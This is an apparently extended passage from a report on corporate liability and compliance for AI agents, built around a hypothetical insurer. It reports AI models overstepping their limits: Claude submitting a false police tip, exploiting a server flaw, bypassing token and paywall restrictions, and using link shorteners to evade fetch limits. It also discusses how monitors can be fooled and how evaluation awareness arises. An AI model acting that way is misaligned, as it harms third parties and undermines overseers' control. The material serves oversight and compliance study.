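On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a site where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form for a real case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" but left the name and contact fields empty, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

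The tip went to spam and never reached detectives. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the model had sent it. The police searched their records and found it only after Anthropic told them. Landymore's (2026) *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* reports that they complained about not hearing of it for months. In a statement, the police reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and said the companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information. Police officials also met Anthropic's representatives, according to Rosenberg's (2026) *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*.

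Two days after telling the police, the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the model's tool for fetching web pages.

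Some cases involved US federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. In most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence".

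Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cut applies to all internal evaluations until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. The summary also reports that Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. But vague tasks are common in ordinary use, so Anthropic also relies on training and classifiers.

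The suspension covered even evaluations that had caused no trouble. Knight, by contrast, fixed only the system involved after one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by using test data in live trading. The SEC criticised it for not asking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

The slow notification is harder to defend. The tip did little harm because it went to the police's spam folder, which Anthropic could not have counted on when its model submitted it. The 81 days also include both the time taken to find the tip and the time taken to tell anyone. A deployer should measure these separately, because better monitoring shortens the first and clearer responsibility shortens the second. An insurer that took 81 days to stop the faulty update would have misled about 5,400 customers.

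### Investigating, and telling the people who need to know

The table sets out how the insurer might respond once it suspects a fault. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Step | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the accountable manager or deputy | Any stop | At once |
| Bring in lawyers and preserve all records | Customers have lost money, or an employee may have known | The same day |
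| Tell the board | More than 100 customers affected, or a senior employee may have known | 24 hours; otherwise in the next regular report |
| Tell customers | The insurer can identify them and explain the error | One week, or at once if they could suffer a loss sooner |
| Tell regulators or prosecutors | A legal duty to report, or evidence of a crime | As the law requires, or promptly after legal advice |

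The investigators should use the logs to find out whether any person knew about the false statements. Nobody whose conduct is in question should run the inquiry or decide what to tell the board. Legal privilege can protect the lawyers' advice from disclosure, but it will not protect the agent's existing logs just because the insurer sends them to a lawyer.

Outsiders who can still limit the harm need to hear early. Philadelphia's police could have searched for the tip in July if they had known to look, and a customer who learns that a policy excludes floods can buy other cover before the next storm. The insurer can search its logs for everyone who received the false statement and offer them a choice, such as cancelling without a fee or keeping the policy with the flood cover the agent promised. It should also pay any claims customers have already made in reliance on the promise. A person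 should approve the letters to customers rather than leave the explanation to the agent that made the error.

Regulated firms must report some incidents. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how British insurers treat their customers, requires a firm to notify it immediately if the firm learns that an employee may have committed a significant fraud against a customer. If the agent's error also exposed personal data, the insurer may have 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator.

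### What to show before a restart

Restarting too early repeats the harm, so the insurer should write down the conditions for restarting before it needs them. After earlier incidents in which Claude took unauthorised actions, Anthropic similarly required each team it had reassigned to meet security exit criteria before returning to its previous role, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

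The insurer should be able to name the cause, show that the correction works and check whether other agents share the fault. It can use the rule of three to calculate how much testing this requires. A random sample of 300 actions with no errors is just enough to rule out an error rate of 1 in 100, and takes 25 hours to check. Ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 error-free actions and 250 hours. Confirming a return to the old rate would take far too long.

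A staged return avoids much of this work. The insurer could go back to the previous version of the model, if the vendor still offers it, or let the new one discuss flood cover only in approved wording. For the first week, reviewers could then read all of its statements about floods.

### Reporting deadlines in California and New York

Two American states have set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days after a critical safety incident is discovered, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both laws are aimed at large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the most advanced models, so neither binds an ordinary deployer such as the example insurer.

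They are also limited to grave events. California's definition covers, for example, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, so the Philadelphia tip would almost certainly not qualify. The reporting period starts when the developer learns of the incident, not when it happens. A developer that took 66 days to notice an incident and another 15 to report it would meet California's deadline, even though the authorities heard about it 81 days after it happened.

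These laws are therefore a weak guide to how fast a UK deployer should act. An insurer could use 72 hours as an outer limit for deciding whether to tell a regulator, but it needs a much shorter deadline for stopping its faulty agent, because the agent would have made 200 false statements by the end of those 72 hours.

### How self-reporting affects a UK prosecution

UK law does not generally oblige a company to report its own fraud to prosecutors, but prosecutors reward companies that do. In guidance published in April 2025, the Serious Fraud Office said that it would invite a company that reported promptly and cooperated fully to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement, unless there were exceptional circumstances. It does not expect the company to finish its investigation before reporting. Judges have cut penalties under these agreements by as much as half, compared with the usual third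 for an early guilty plea. On a £9 million fine, the company could pay £4.5 million instead of £6 million and avoid a conviction.

Self-reporting does not guarantee that a company will avoid prosecution. Skansen reported itself, helped investigators and was still charged, although it went to the police several years before this guidance existed. A report also gives prosecutors evidence they might never have found. A company that trusts its procedures may prefer to keep quiet and rely on the defence if it is charged. That is risky when customers have complaints in writing and any employee can contact the authorities, because the company loses most of the credit for coming forward if someone else reports first.

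Whether the insurer has a crime to report depends on what its employees knew. If none of them knew that the faulty update was misleading customers, the insurer should take the matter to the Financial Conduct Authority and the customers rather than prosecutors. If the logs show that the sales manager closed 50 alerts to protect a bonus, the insurer has evidence of a crime and should take legal advice that day on whether to report it. Good logs shorten this inquiry from months to days, so prosecutors may come to expect faster reports about AI agents than about human sales staff.

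Self-reporting cannot strengthen the procedures defence, but stopping the agent quickly can help if the fraud is continuing. Each false statement that the manager knowingly lets the agent make is arguably a separate fraud, so a court would look at the insurer's procedures on each date. The insurer could rely on a control added on day 10 to defend a statement made on day 20, but not one made on day 5. Suspending the agent on day 2 would have prevented all the later statements.

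## The criticism that compliance programmes exist only on paper

The example insurer could put every control described so far into a policy, have its board approve the policy, and still let its sales agent mislead 20 customers a month. This would be paper compliance, a programme that exists in documents but does little to change conduct. Scholars have criticised compliance programmes on this ground since at least the 1990s, mostly using evidence about American companies. Their criticism matters for failure-to-prevent offences because, if courts cannot tell good procedures from imitations, a defence meant for companies with good procedures will also protect companies with imitations.

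### Why a firm might choose a cheap programme

The best-known version of the argument dates from 2003, when scandals at Enron and other companies had led American lawmakers to demand more internal controls. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argues from four premises:

1. The law treats a firm much more leniently if it can show that it had an effective compliance programme.
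2. Other firms can easily copy the visible signs of an effective programme, such as a code of conduct and staff training.
3. Courts and regulators find it hard to judge whether a programme really works, especially after something has gone wrong.
4. Some misconduct is profitable, either for the firm or for the managers who run it.

A firm can therefore copy the visible signs of a compliance programme, continue the profitable misconduct and face a smaller penalty if someone discovers it. The law then deters too little. Krawiec adds that honest firms waste money, because they have to buy the same structures in case a court compares them with the rest of their industry.

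She also explains why the standard tends to favour visible structures. Lawmakers use vague words such as "effective", and lawyers, consultants and compliance staff work out what they mean. These people earn their living from compliance programmes, so they have little reason to conclude that a programme is useless. The UK's requirement for "reasonable" procedures is just as vague, and companies that sell software for supervising AI agents have the same financial interest in how it is interpreted.

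Krawiec accepts that not every programme is a sham and that most managers probably want their firms to obey the law. She objects to a legal rule that rewards sham and real programmes equally. Her argument therefore depends most on the third premise, because a firm would gain very little by copying the signs of a real programme if courts could reliably identify one that did nothing.

### Compliance as insurance

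*Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (Laufer, 1999) compares a compliance programme to an insurance policy. People sometimes take less care once they are insured, which economists call moral hazard. Laufer argues that a firm which treats compliance as risk management will buy just enough of it to shift liability to its employees. Beyond that point, more spending brings no further legal protection, so the firm has less reason to be careful. He expects the problem to be worst in firms that spend the minimum and whose senior managers quietly tolerate misconduct.

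Companies then shift the blame to junior employees. American sentencing rules treat a company more harshly if senior managers took part in the crime, which gives it a reason to show that a "wayward" junior employee acted alone. Laufer describes company lawyers helping prosecutors build cases against such employees.

His evidence that misconduct was common is stronger than his evidence that compliance programmes made firms careless. In one survey of 1,694 large and medium-sized American firms, 27% of respondents said their organisation knowingly broke the law at least sometimes, and 45% of employees felt pressure to cut corners. These figures do not show how these firms would have behaved without a programme. The comparison with insurance is also imperfect. A policyholder usually knows what the policy covers, but a firm cannot be sure that a court will accept its programme, so it has some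 reason to do more than the minimum.

### How often judges accepted a policy without examining it

American employment cases offer the best evidence on whether courts make the mistake that Krawiec describes. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges deferred to employers' policies and procedures more often over time.

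A later article on the same opinions, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, explains how they measured deference. The researchers put the opinions in date order and took every fiftieth. Law students with at least 100 hours of training then looked for 45 types of organisational structure, such as grievance procedures and formal evaluations. They recorded deference if the judge treated a structure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated and did one of three things:

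- never considered whether the structure was adequate;
- called it adequate despite strong evidence in the opinion that it was not;
- admitted that it was inadequate but relied on it anyway.

In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, for example, the employer's policy told staff to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser. The policy also gave no protection against retaliation. The court acknowledged these features but found for the employer, observing that "any reasonable policy will do". The example insurer's programme would have a similar flaw if complaints about the sales agent went only to the sales manager.

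Trial courts deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. The researchers found no deference in appeal court opinions before 1980, but found it in almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

Krieger and colleagues then compared deference with case outcomes. Employees won at least a partial victory in 43% of all the opinions. The table applies the study's estimates to a hypothetical case in which the employee would otherwise have had a 43% chance of such a victory.

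| What the judge did with one of the employer's structures | Employee's chance of at least a partial victory |
|---|---|
| Accepted it without real examination | About 20% |
| Examined it and found it adequate | About 19% |
| Examined it and found it inadequate | About 98% |

Judges gave no real scrutiny to about half of the structures they considered relevant. An unexamined policy helped the employer almost as much as one the judge had examined and approved.

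The study cannot show that deference caused the employers' victories. A judge might have decided for the employer on other grounds and mentioned the policy afterwards to support the decision. Two findings make this less likely to be the whole explanation. The association between deference and employer victories was stronger in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also remained just as strong in 450 opinions on intentional discrimination where the employer had asked for judgment without a trial, even though judges deciding such requests must not draw inferences against the employee.

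According to Edelman and colleagues, judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little clout, or when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as motive. The section 199 defence at least concerns procedures, which a court can examine. But nobody could repeat this study on English juries, which give no reasons for their verdicts. The Skansen jury rejected the company's policies, but another jury could accept similar ones, and nobody would learn whether the jurors had asked how those policies worked.

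### Whether programmes reduce wrongdoing

When Krawiec reviewed the research, she found only three large studies of the kind of programme that the US Sentencing Guidelines recommend. None found that it deterred lawbreaking. One compared 485 corporations' codes of conduct with the legal actions that four federal agencies took against them between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship. The most recent examined workplace safety violations over time and found that the recommended structures had no effect on violations overall, and that firms with more of these structures had more wilful and repeat violations.

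The researchers suspected that some firms were using their programmes to hide managers' involvement or to reduce their liability. A more innocent explanation is that firms with serious violations came under pressure to adopt a programme.

Later studies are more encouraging about some measures and quite discouraging about others. In *Corporate Compliance Systems* (2009), Christine Parker and Vibeke Nielsen used a survey of 999 large Australian businesses about competition and consumer law. Businesses with more of a formal system reported somewhat better compliance management in practice, but managers' commitment and the firm's resources also mattered. The results were self-reported, and better compliance management does not necessarily mean fewer violations.

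Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly came closer to measuring results in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). For 708 private American workplaces, they compared when each adopted various diversity measures with its reports to the government, from 1971 to 2002, on who held management jobs. Diversity training and diversity evaluations of managers achieved little, while giving people responsibility for results worked better. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds of a manager being a white woman rose by about 19%, a black woman by 27% and a black man by 12%.

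Dobbin and Kalev later studied harassment programmes at 805 companies over 32 years, in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (2019). They could not observe harassment directly, so they counted women managers, reasoning that harassment drives women out of their jobs. The number rose after companies trained managers to notice and stop harassment, but fell after they introduced formal grievance procedures. American courts had been accepting such procedures as evidence of reasonable care.

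In *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes tested whether companies' whistleblowing hotlines worked. He sent enquiries about possible misconduct to nearly 250 companies and met obstacles at about a fifth of them, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that rejected messages. The companies could have found these faults by testing the hotlines themselves.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make audits that exist only on paper effective. Factories there were already subject to a legal pollution limit and audits, but they chose and paid the auditors, who often reported false readings just below the limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe randomly assigning some factories to a system in which a central fund paid the auditors, the researchers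 chose which auditor went where, and other people repeated some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. For the insurer, this is a reason to keep the sales department from choosing or paying whoever checks its agent.

### What selection effects hide

Apart from the Gujarat experiment, these studies compare organisations that chose their own measures, so they cannot show what effect the measures had. A well-run firm may adopt a good programme and also break the law less for other reasons, which would make the programme look more effective than it is. A firm already in trouble may adopt one because a regulator insists, which would make the programme look less effective than it is.

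Counting violations can also mislead, because a good programme finds more of them. Suppose another insurer never checks its sales agent and learns of two false statements a year from complaints. The example insurer's monitor, which catches 90% of false statements, would flag 216 a year. A study that counted recorded violations would rank the insurer that never checks as far more compliant.

Court records are also biased, because they omit misconduct that a programme prevented and disputes that the parties settled. The discrimination opinions can therefore show how judges reason about policies, but not how many of those policies worked.

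Some common compliance measures seem to have done little or even made things worse, while others, including clear responsibility and independent checks, show better results. This evidence does not support the strongest version of the criticism, that compliance programmes in general achieve nothing. But it also gives a court no reason to assume that a programme works because it has the usual parts.

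### Human oversight that nobody can perform

Research on AI rules suggests that the criticism can apply even to a sincere firm. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to supervise automated decisions. Some ban decisions made wholly by software, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can supervise algorithms effectively, which people mostly cannot do. In the experiments he reviews, people often failed to recognise when an algorithm was wrong, and sometimes overrode it when it was right.

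Green thinks such a policy can be worse than useless because it makes a flawed system look safe. An agency then adopts software it would otherwise have rejected, and both the agency and the vendor can blame the human reviewer when the software fails. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to produce evidence that the algorithm suits the task and that people can actually oversee it.

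Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which supports Green's concern. However, Green studied government decisions about people, and some of an AI agent's actions are much easier to check. A reviewer can read a customer's policy to establish whether it covers flooding, while an official judging whether a defendant will reoffend has nothing comparable to consult.

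In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argues that a person who operates or oversees an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. The title compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, let it stall. Many public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had left them unprepared.

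An approval step could do the same to an insurance reviewer. If the insurer gives one reviewer 190 requests a day and the reviewer releases a false statement about flood cover, the log will contain the reviewer's name. An honest mistake is not fraud, but the reviewer could still lose their job over it, and the insurer could describe it as an individual's lapse in a sound system. This is very close to Laufer's complaint about "wayward" employees, except that the reviewer has done nothing dishonest.

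### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test case for a duty that firms can satisfy with a document. The law, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions about hiring and promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law sets no limit on how biased the software can be, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using it.

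For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the results, much as a job applicant would. The students found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that theirs did not "substantially assist" a decision because a recruiter had the final say. The law left that judgement to the employer and did not require it to publish its reasons, so an outsider could not tell an exempt employer from one that was ignoring the law.

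The city did not do much better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city department had enforced the law. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had relied mainly on complaints, but rejected applicants can rarely know that software played a part.

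Under the UK fraud offence, an organisation that offers no evidence in a section 199 trial will fail to prove its defence, whereas a New York employer that published nothing usually faced no consequences. This advantage of the UK offence exists only after someone has started a prosecution.

### AI policies that firms adopt but do not carry out

Many firms may not even know which agents their policies should cover. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations now use AI agents without approval, and that directors often don't know. They cite no survey, so this is an informed impression. They also argue that ignorance would not excuse directors, who have a duty to inform themselves. A rule against unapproved agents achieves little unless someone searches for them. If Blycha and colleagues are right, an insurer could supervise every agent on its approved list and still have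 a policy that exists only on paper, because the agents most likely to cause trouble would not be on the list.

A lawsuit against OpenAI may test whether an AI developer's safety practices match its public statements. California sued the company on 16 November 2026 over a series of alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. No court has ruled on these allegations.

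A firm that carries out its policy may still have little control over its agents. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision is meaningful only if reviewers can see what the agent is doing and have the expertise, authority and practical capacity to act. They warn that governance can otherwise become "performative", because nobody can reliably explain why an agent behaved as it did. This objection applies more strongly to controls that depend on understanding the agent than to simple limits, such as a cap on refunds.

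Regulators can also weaken a duty, often unintentionally. Data protection law and UK financial regulation both require firms to achieve certain outcomes, and in theory the reason for a failure is irrelevant. For example, the Dutch tax authority's scoring software marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection regulator rejected the argument.

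Reed and colleagues describe how such a duty becomes less strict in practice. The regulator publishes guidance on how to comply, and its enforcement policy then states or implies that a firm which followed the guidance will only have to correct its practices for the future. Following the guidance usually means setting up a governance system, which can reduce a risk but not remove it, so a heavy penalty for an isolated failure starts to seem unfair. The firm in effect owes a duty of "due diligence", which Reed and colleagues consider stricter than reasonable care but much less strict than a guarantee of the outcome.

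Section 199 begins with a standard of reasonableness, which leaves less room to weaken it. The Home Office has also said that following its guidance does not guarantee the defence. But jurors judging an unfamiliar technology may find a checklist attractive, and a defendant that had completed every item would certainly present it in court.

### How much a reverse burden helps

Defenders of the failure-to-prevent model can reply that vagueness is dangerous for a firm that has to prove its defence. Skansen could not show that its staff had read its policies, and the jury convicted it.

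American harassment law shows that a reverse burden of proof is not enough by itself, and how closely a court examines the evidence may matter more than who has to produce it. Since 1998 an employer has been able to avoid liability for some harassment by supervisors if it proves that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct the problem, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. The employer's burden is similar to a defendant's under section 199. Yet Krawiec found that many lower courts treated a policy and a complaints procedure as sufficient proof of reasonable care. In 2002 an appeal court held that a Tennessee government department was entitled to win as a matter of law. The department had a harassment policy, a complaints procedure that the employee had not used, and a two-hour training session.

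The burden also has no effect on a firm that expects never to face trial. The insurer's monitor costs about £60,000 a year in reviewers' time. Suppose a conviction would cost the insurer £10 million, and a jury would accept its defence 80% of the time if it had monitored the agent but only 20% if it had just written a policy. Monitoring would then save the insurer an average of £6 million per prosecution. If the insurer cared only about the penalty, monitoring would be worth paying for only when the chance of prosecution was above 1% a year.

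A selfish firm might still choose a paper programme even though the jury in this example is fairly good at recognising one. The calculation ignores the insurer's reputation and the action its regulator could take, both of which may worry the insurer more than a trial. It also ignores the customers, who would save £432,000 a year. But prosecutors had not used the fraud offence in any publicised case during its first year, and if cases are this rare, Krawiec's argument does not depend on courts being easily fooled.

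### Why agents make a paper programme easier to expose

Krawiec's third premise, that courts cannot judge whether a programme works, is weaker for AI agents than for people. An agent's logs can cover both its messages and their review, whereas nobody has a complete record of what 50 salespeople told their customers or how carefully their managers listened. Prosecutors already intend to look beyond a firm's documents. If a firm claimed that staff reviewed every explanation of flood cover, prosecutors could check by counting the logged reviews.

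This gives courts a better test of the defence than the one many American judges applied to harassment policies. A court could ask how many false statements the monitor flagged, how many the reviewers confirmed and how soon the insurer told the customers. A firm whose programme existed only on paper would struggle to answer, because it would lack the records that a working programme ordinarily produces.

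Firms can fake records too, though it takes more effort. If prosecutors treat four-second reviews as suspicious, bored reviewers will learn to leave each request open for two minutes. A firm can also choose not to log the awkward parts of its agent's work. Measures of results are harder to fake than measures of activity. An outsider can compare a sample of the agent's messages with customers' policies and count the false statements, and that count does not depend on how diligent the reviewers appeared.

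Records do little to answer Green's criticism, because they may only document in detail that people cannot do the job. But a log showing that reviewers missed five out of six false statements would at least make that failure visible. Once the insurer had seen the log, its continued reliance on those reviewers would be very hard to defend as reasonable.

### What strict liability would cost

Critics who think courts will never be able to tell a paper programme from a real one might prefer strict liability, because a firm that had to pay for all the harm its agent did would gain nothing from having a paper programme.

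Criminal penalties complicate this, because monitoring also creates evidence. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, compare strict liability with rules that reduce a firm's liability if it has a compliance programme or reports wrongdoing. An example with invented numbers illustrates their central concern about strict liability. Suppose that a firm's employees commit ten frauds a year and the authorities discover one. Monitoring would cut the frauds to five, but its records would help the authorities prove three. The firm's penalties would triple even though it had halved its wrongdoing, so it would be better off not monitoring.

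Arlen and Kraakman favour mixed rules, under which a firm remains liable but pays less if it has monitored its staff and reported what it found. Krawiec lists them among the supporters of the sentencing credit that she criticises. Even so, their approach partly addresses her criticism, because a smaller reward makes a paper programme less valuable. The American credit can cut a fine by about 60%, so a convincing paper programme could save a firm about £6 million on a £10 million fine. Under section 199, a successful defence means an acquittal, so the same programme would save the full £10 million.

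### The criticisms that remain

None of these replies addresses how blame shifts to junior staff. The procedures defence may even encourage this, because an insurer on trial will want the jury to see its sales manager as someone who evaded sound controls. Sometimes that will be true, and a court can test it by examining the decisions of people senior to whoever made the mistake. If a reviewer missed a false statement because they had to check 190 requests a day, the insurer should have to explain who set that number and whether anyone had warned that person it was too high.

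Laufer's point about minimum spending also still holds, and may become more serious as the law develops. While nobody knows what a court will accept, a cautious firm has a reason to do more than seems necessary. Once a court has approved a particular set of controls, consultants will sell that set, and firms will have less reason to ask whether it suits their own agents. Edelman and her colleagues observed a similar process in employment law, where judges began to treat a structure as a sign of compliance after it had become common among employers. The first UK judge to give reasons in a case about AI agents could limit this by explaining what the controls achieved, such as how many errors they caught and how quickly the firm corrected them, instead of only naming the controls.

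## Testing the programme and judging it in a worked case

A deployer can measure how well its controls work by planting bad actions and counting how many its staff and software catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In undercover tests at US airport checkpoints, investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked figures from 2015.

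### Planting false statements

Each month, the example insurer could have someone outside the sales department write 100 false statements about cover and put them in agent messages addressed to invented customers. These messages would go through the monitor and the reviewers in the usual way. For each statement, the insurer would record whether the monitor flagged it, whether a reviewer recognised it as false, and how long each step took.

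Suppose the monitor flags 90 of the 100 and the reviewers recognise 88 of those. The insurer's detection rate is 88%, which measures the monitor and the reviewers together.

The number of tests matters too. If the insurer catches 88 of 100 planted statements, its true detection rate is probably between 80% and 93%. If it catches 22 of 25, which is also 88%, the true rate could be between about 70% and 96%.

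Planting false statements also gives reviewers more errors to find. People who search for rare things tend to miss them, and normally fewer than 1 in 100 of the insurer's flags is a real error. With 90 planted statements among the flags, about 1 in 20 flagged statements would be false. Reading the planted statements would take seven and a half hours a month and cost £225.

The main weakness of a planted test is that it measures only the errors its writer thought of. A monitor can easily catch a message saying that a policy covers floods when it doesn't, but it will find it much harder to catch one that describes the cover accurately and leaves out an exclusion. The insurer should base its tests on mistakes the agent has made, spread them across web chats, emails and phone calls, and plant some at night and at weekends. A monitor might also behave differently if it can tell that a message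 is artificial. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this problem, known as evaluation awareness, among the limits of testing a model shortly before its release.

The insurer should also test the controls on its managers, since section 199 depends on a human acting dishonestly. Someone could request that the agent's goal be changed to "maximise completed sales" and see whether the person who approves changes rejects it.

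Whoever designed the controls should not write the tests, because they know what the controls can catch and will tend to test for that. METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring when it tested the system in 2026.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies brought in outside assessors in late 2026, after their agents had repeatedly acted without permission. The arrangements concern developers, but they show which terms determine how far an outsider's opinion can be relied on.

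Until then, outsiders often saw very little. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

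OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

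The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest published terms. The Transluce terms come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the Apollo terms come from Mowshowitz's quotations and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | For six weeks: a handful of models, selected evaluations and many past transcripts | For four months: selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
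| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in categories agreed in advance | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| What the assessor can say about these limits | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected its conclusions | How redactions affected its conclusions, and which questions it could not assess |

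*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic's categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. Anthropic itself decides whether something belongs in a category.

The terms for METR's November report were broader. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. It saw far more than the earlier reviewers, who had weaker rights but had nothing redacted, and it could show readers only part of what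 it saw. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement. A court might not have to, because the Serious Fraud Office can compel a company to hand over the full version.

Critics say OpenAI's arrangements fall short of the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied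 that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These restrictions matter because staff often know about problems that the documents leave out. At the example insurer, the policy might require careful approvals, but any reviewer could explain that nobody has time for them.

Payment is another weak point. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat experiment gives good reason to worry when a company chooses and pays its own assessors.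 Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and office space.

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the statute the first state law of its kind. The law will not cover the example insurer. The insurer could ask its vendor for any published audit results, but an audit of a developer would not establish whether a sales agent describes flood cover correctly. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says in the EconoTimes article that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it.

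The insurer therefore needs its own outside tester. It can offer the tester better terms than the developers do because it has fewer secrets to protect. The tester should choose which messages to check, speak to any reviewer in private, and send the full report to the board.

### The T.J. Hooper and common practice

A firm accused of doing too little will often reply that its competitors did no more. An American appeal court rejected this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the east coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Weather broadcasts would have warned the tugs in time to take shelter, but neither had a working radio receiver. Only one tug company routinely supplied radios.

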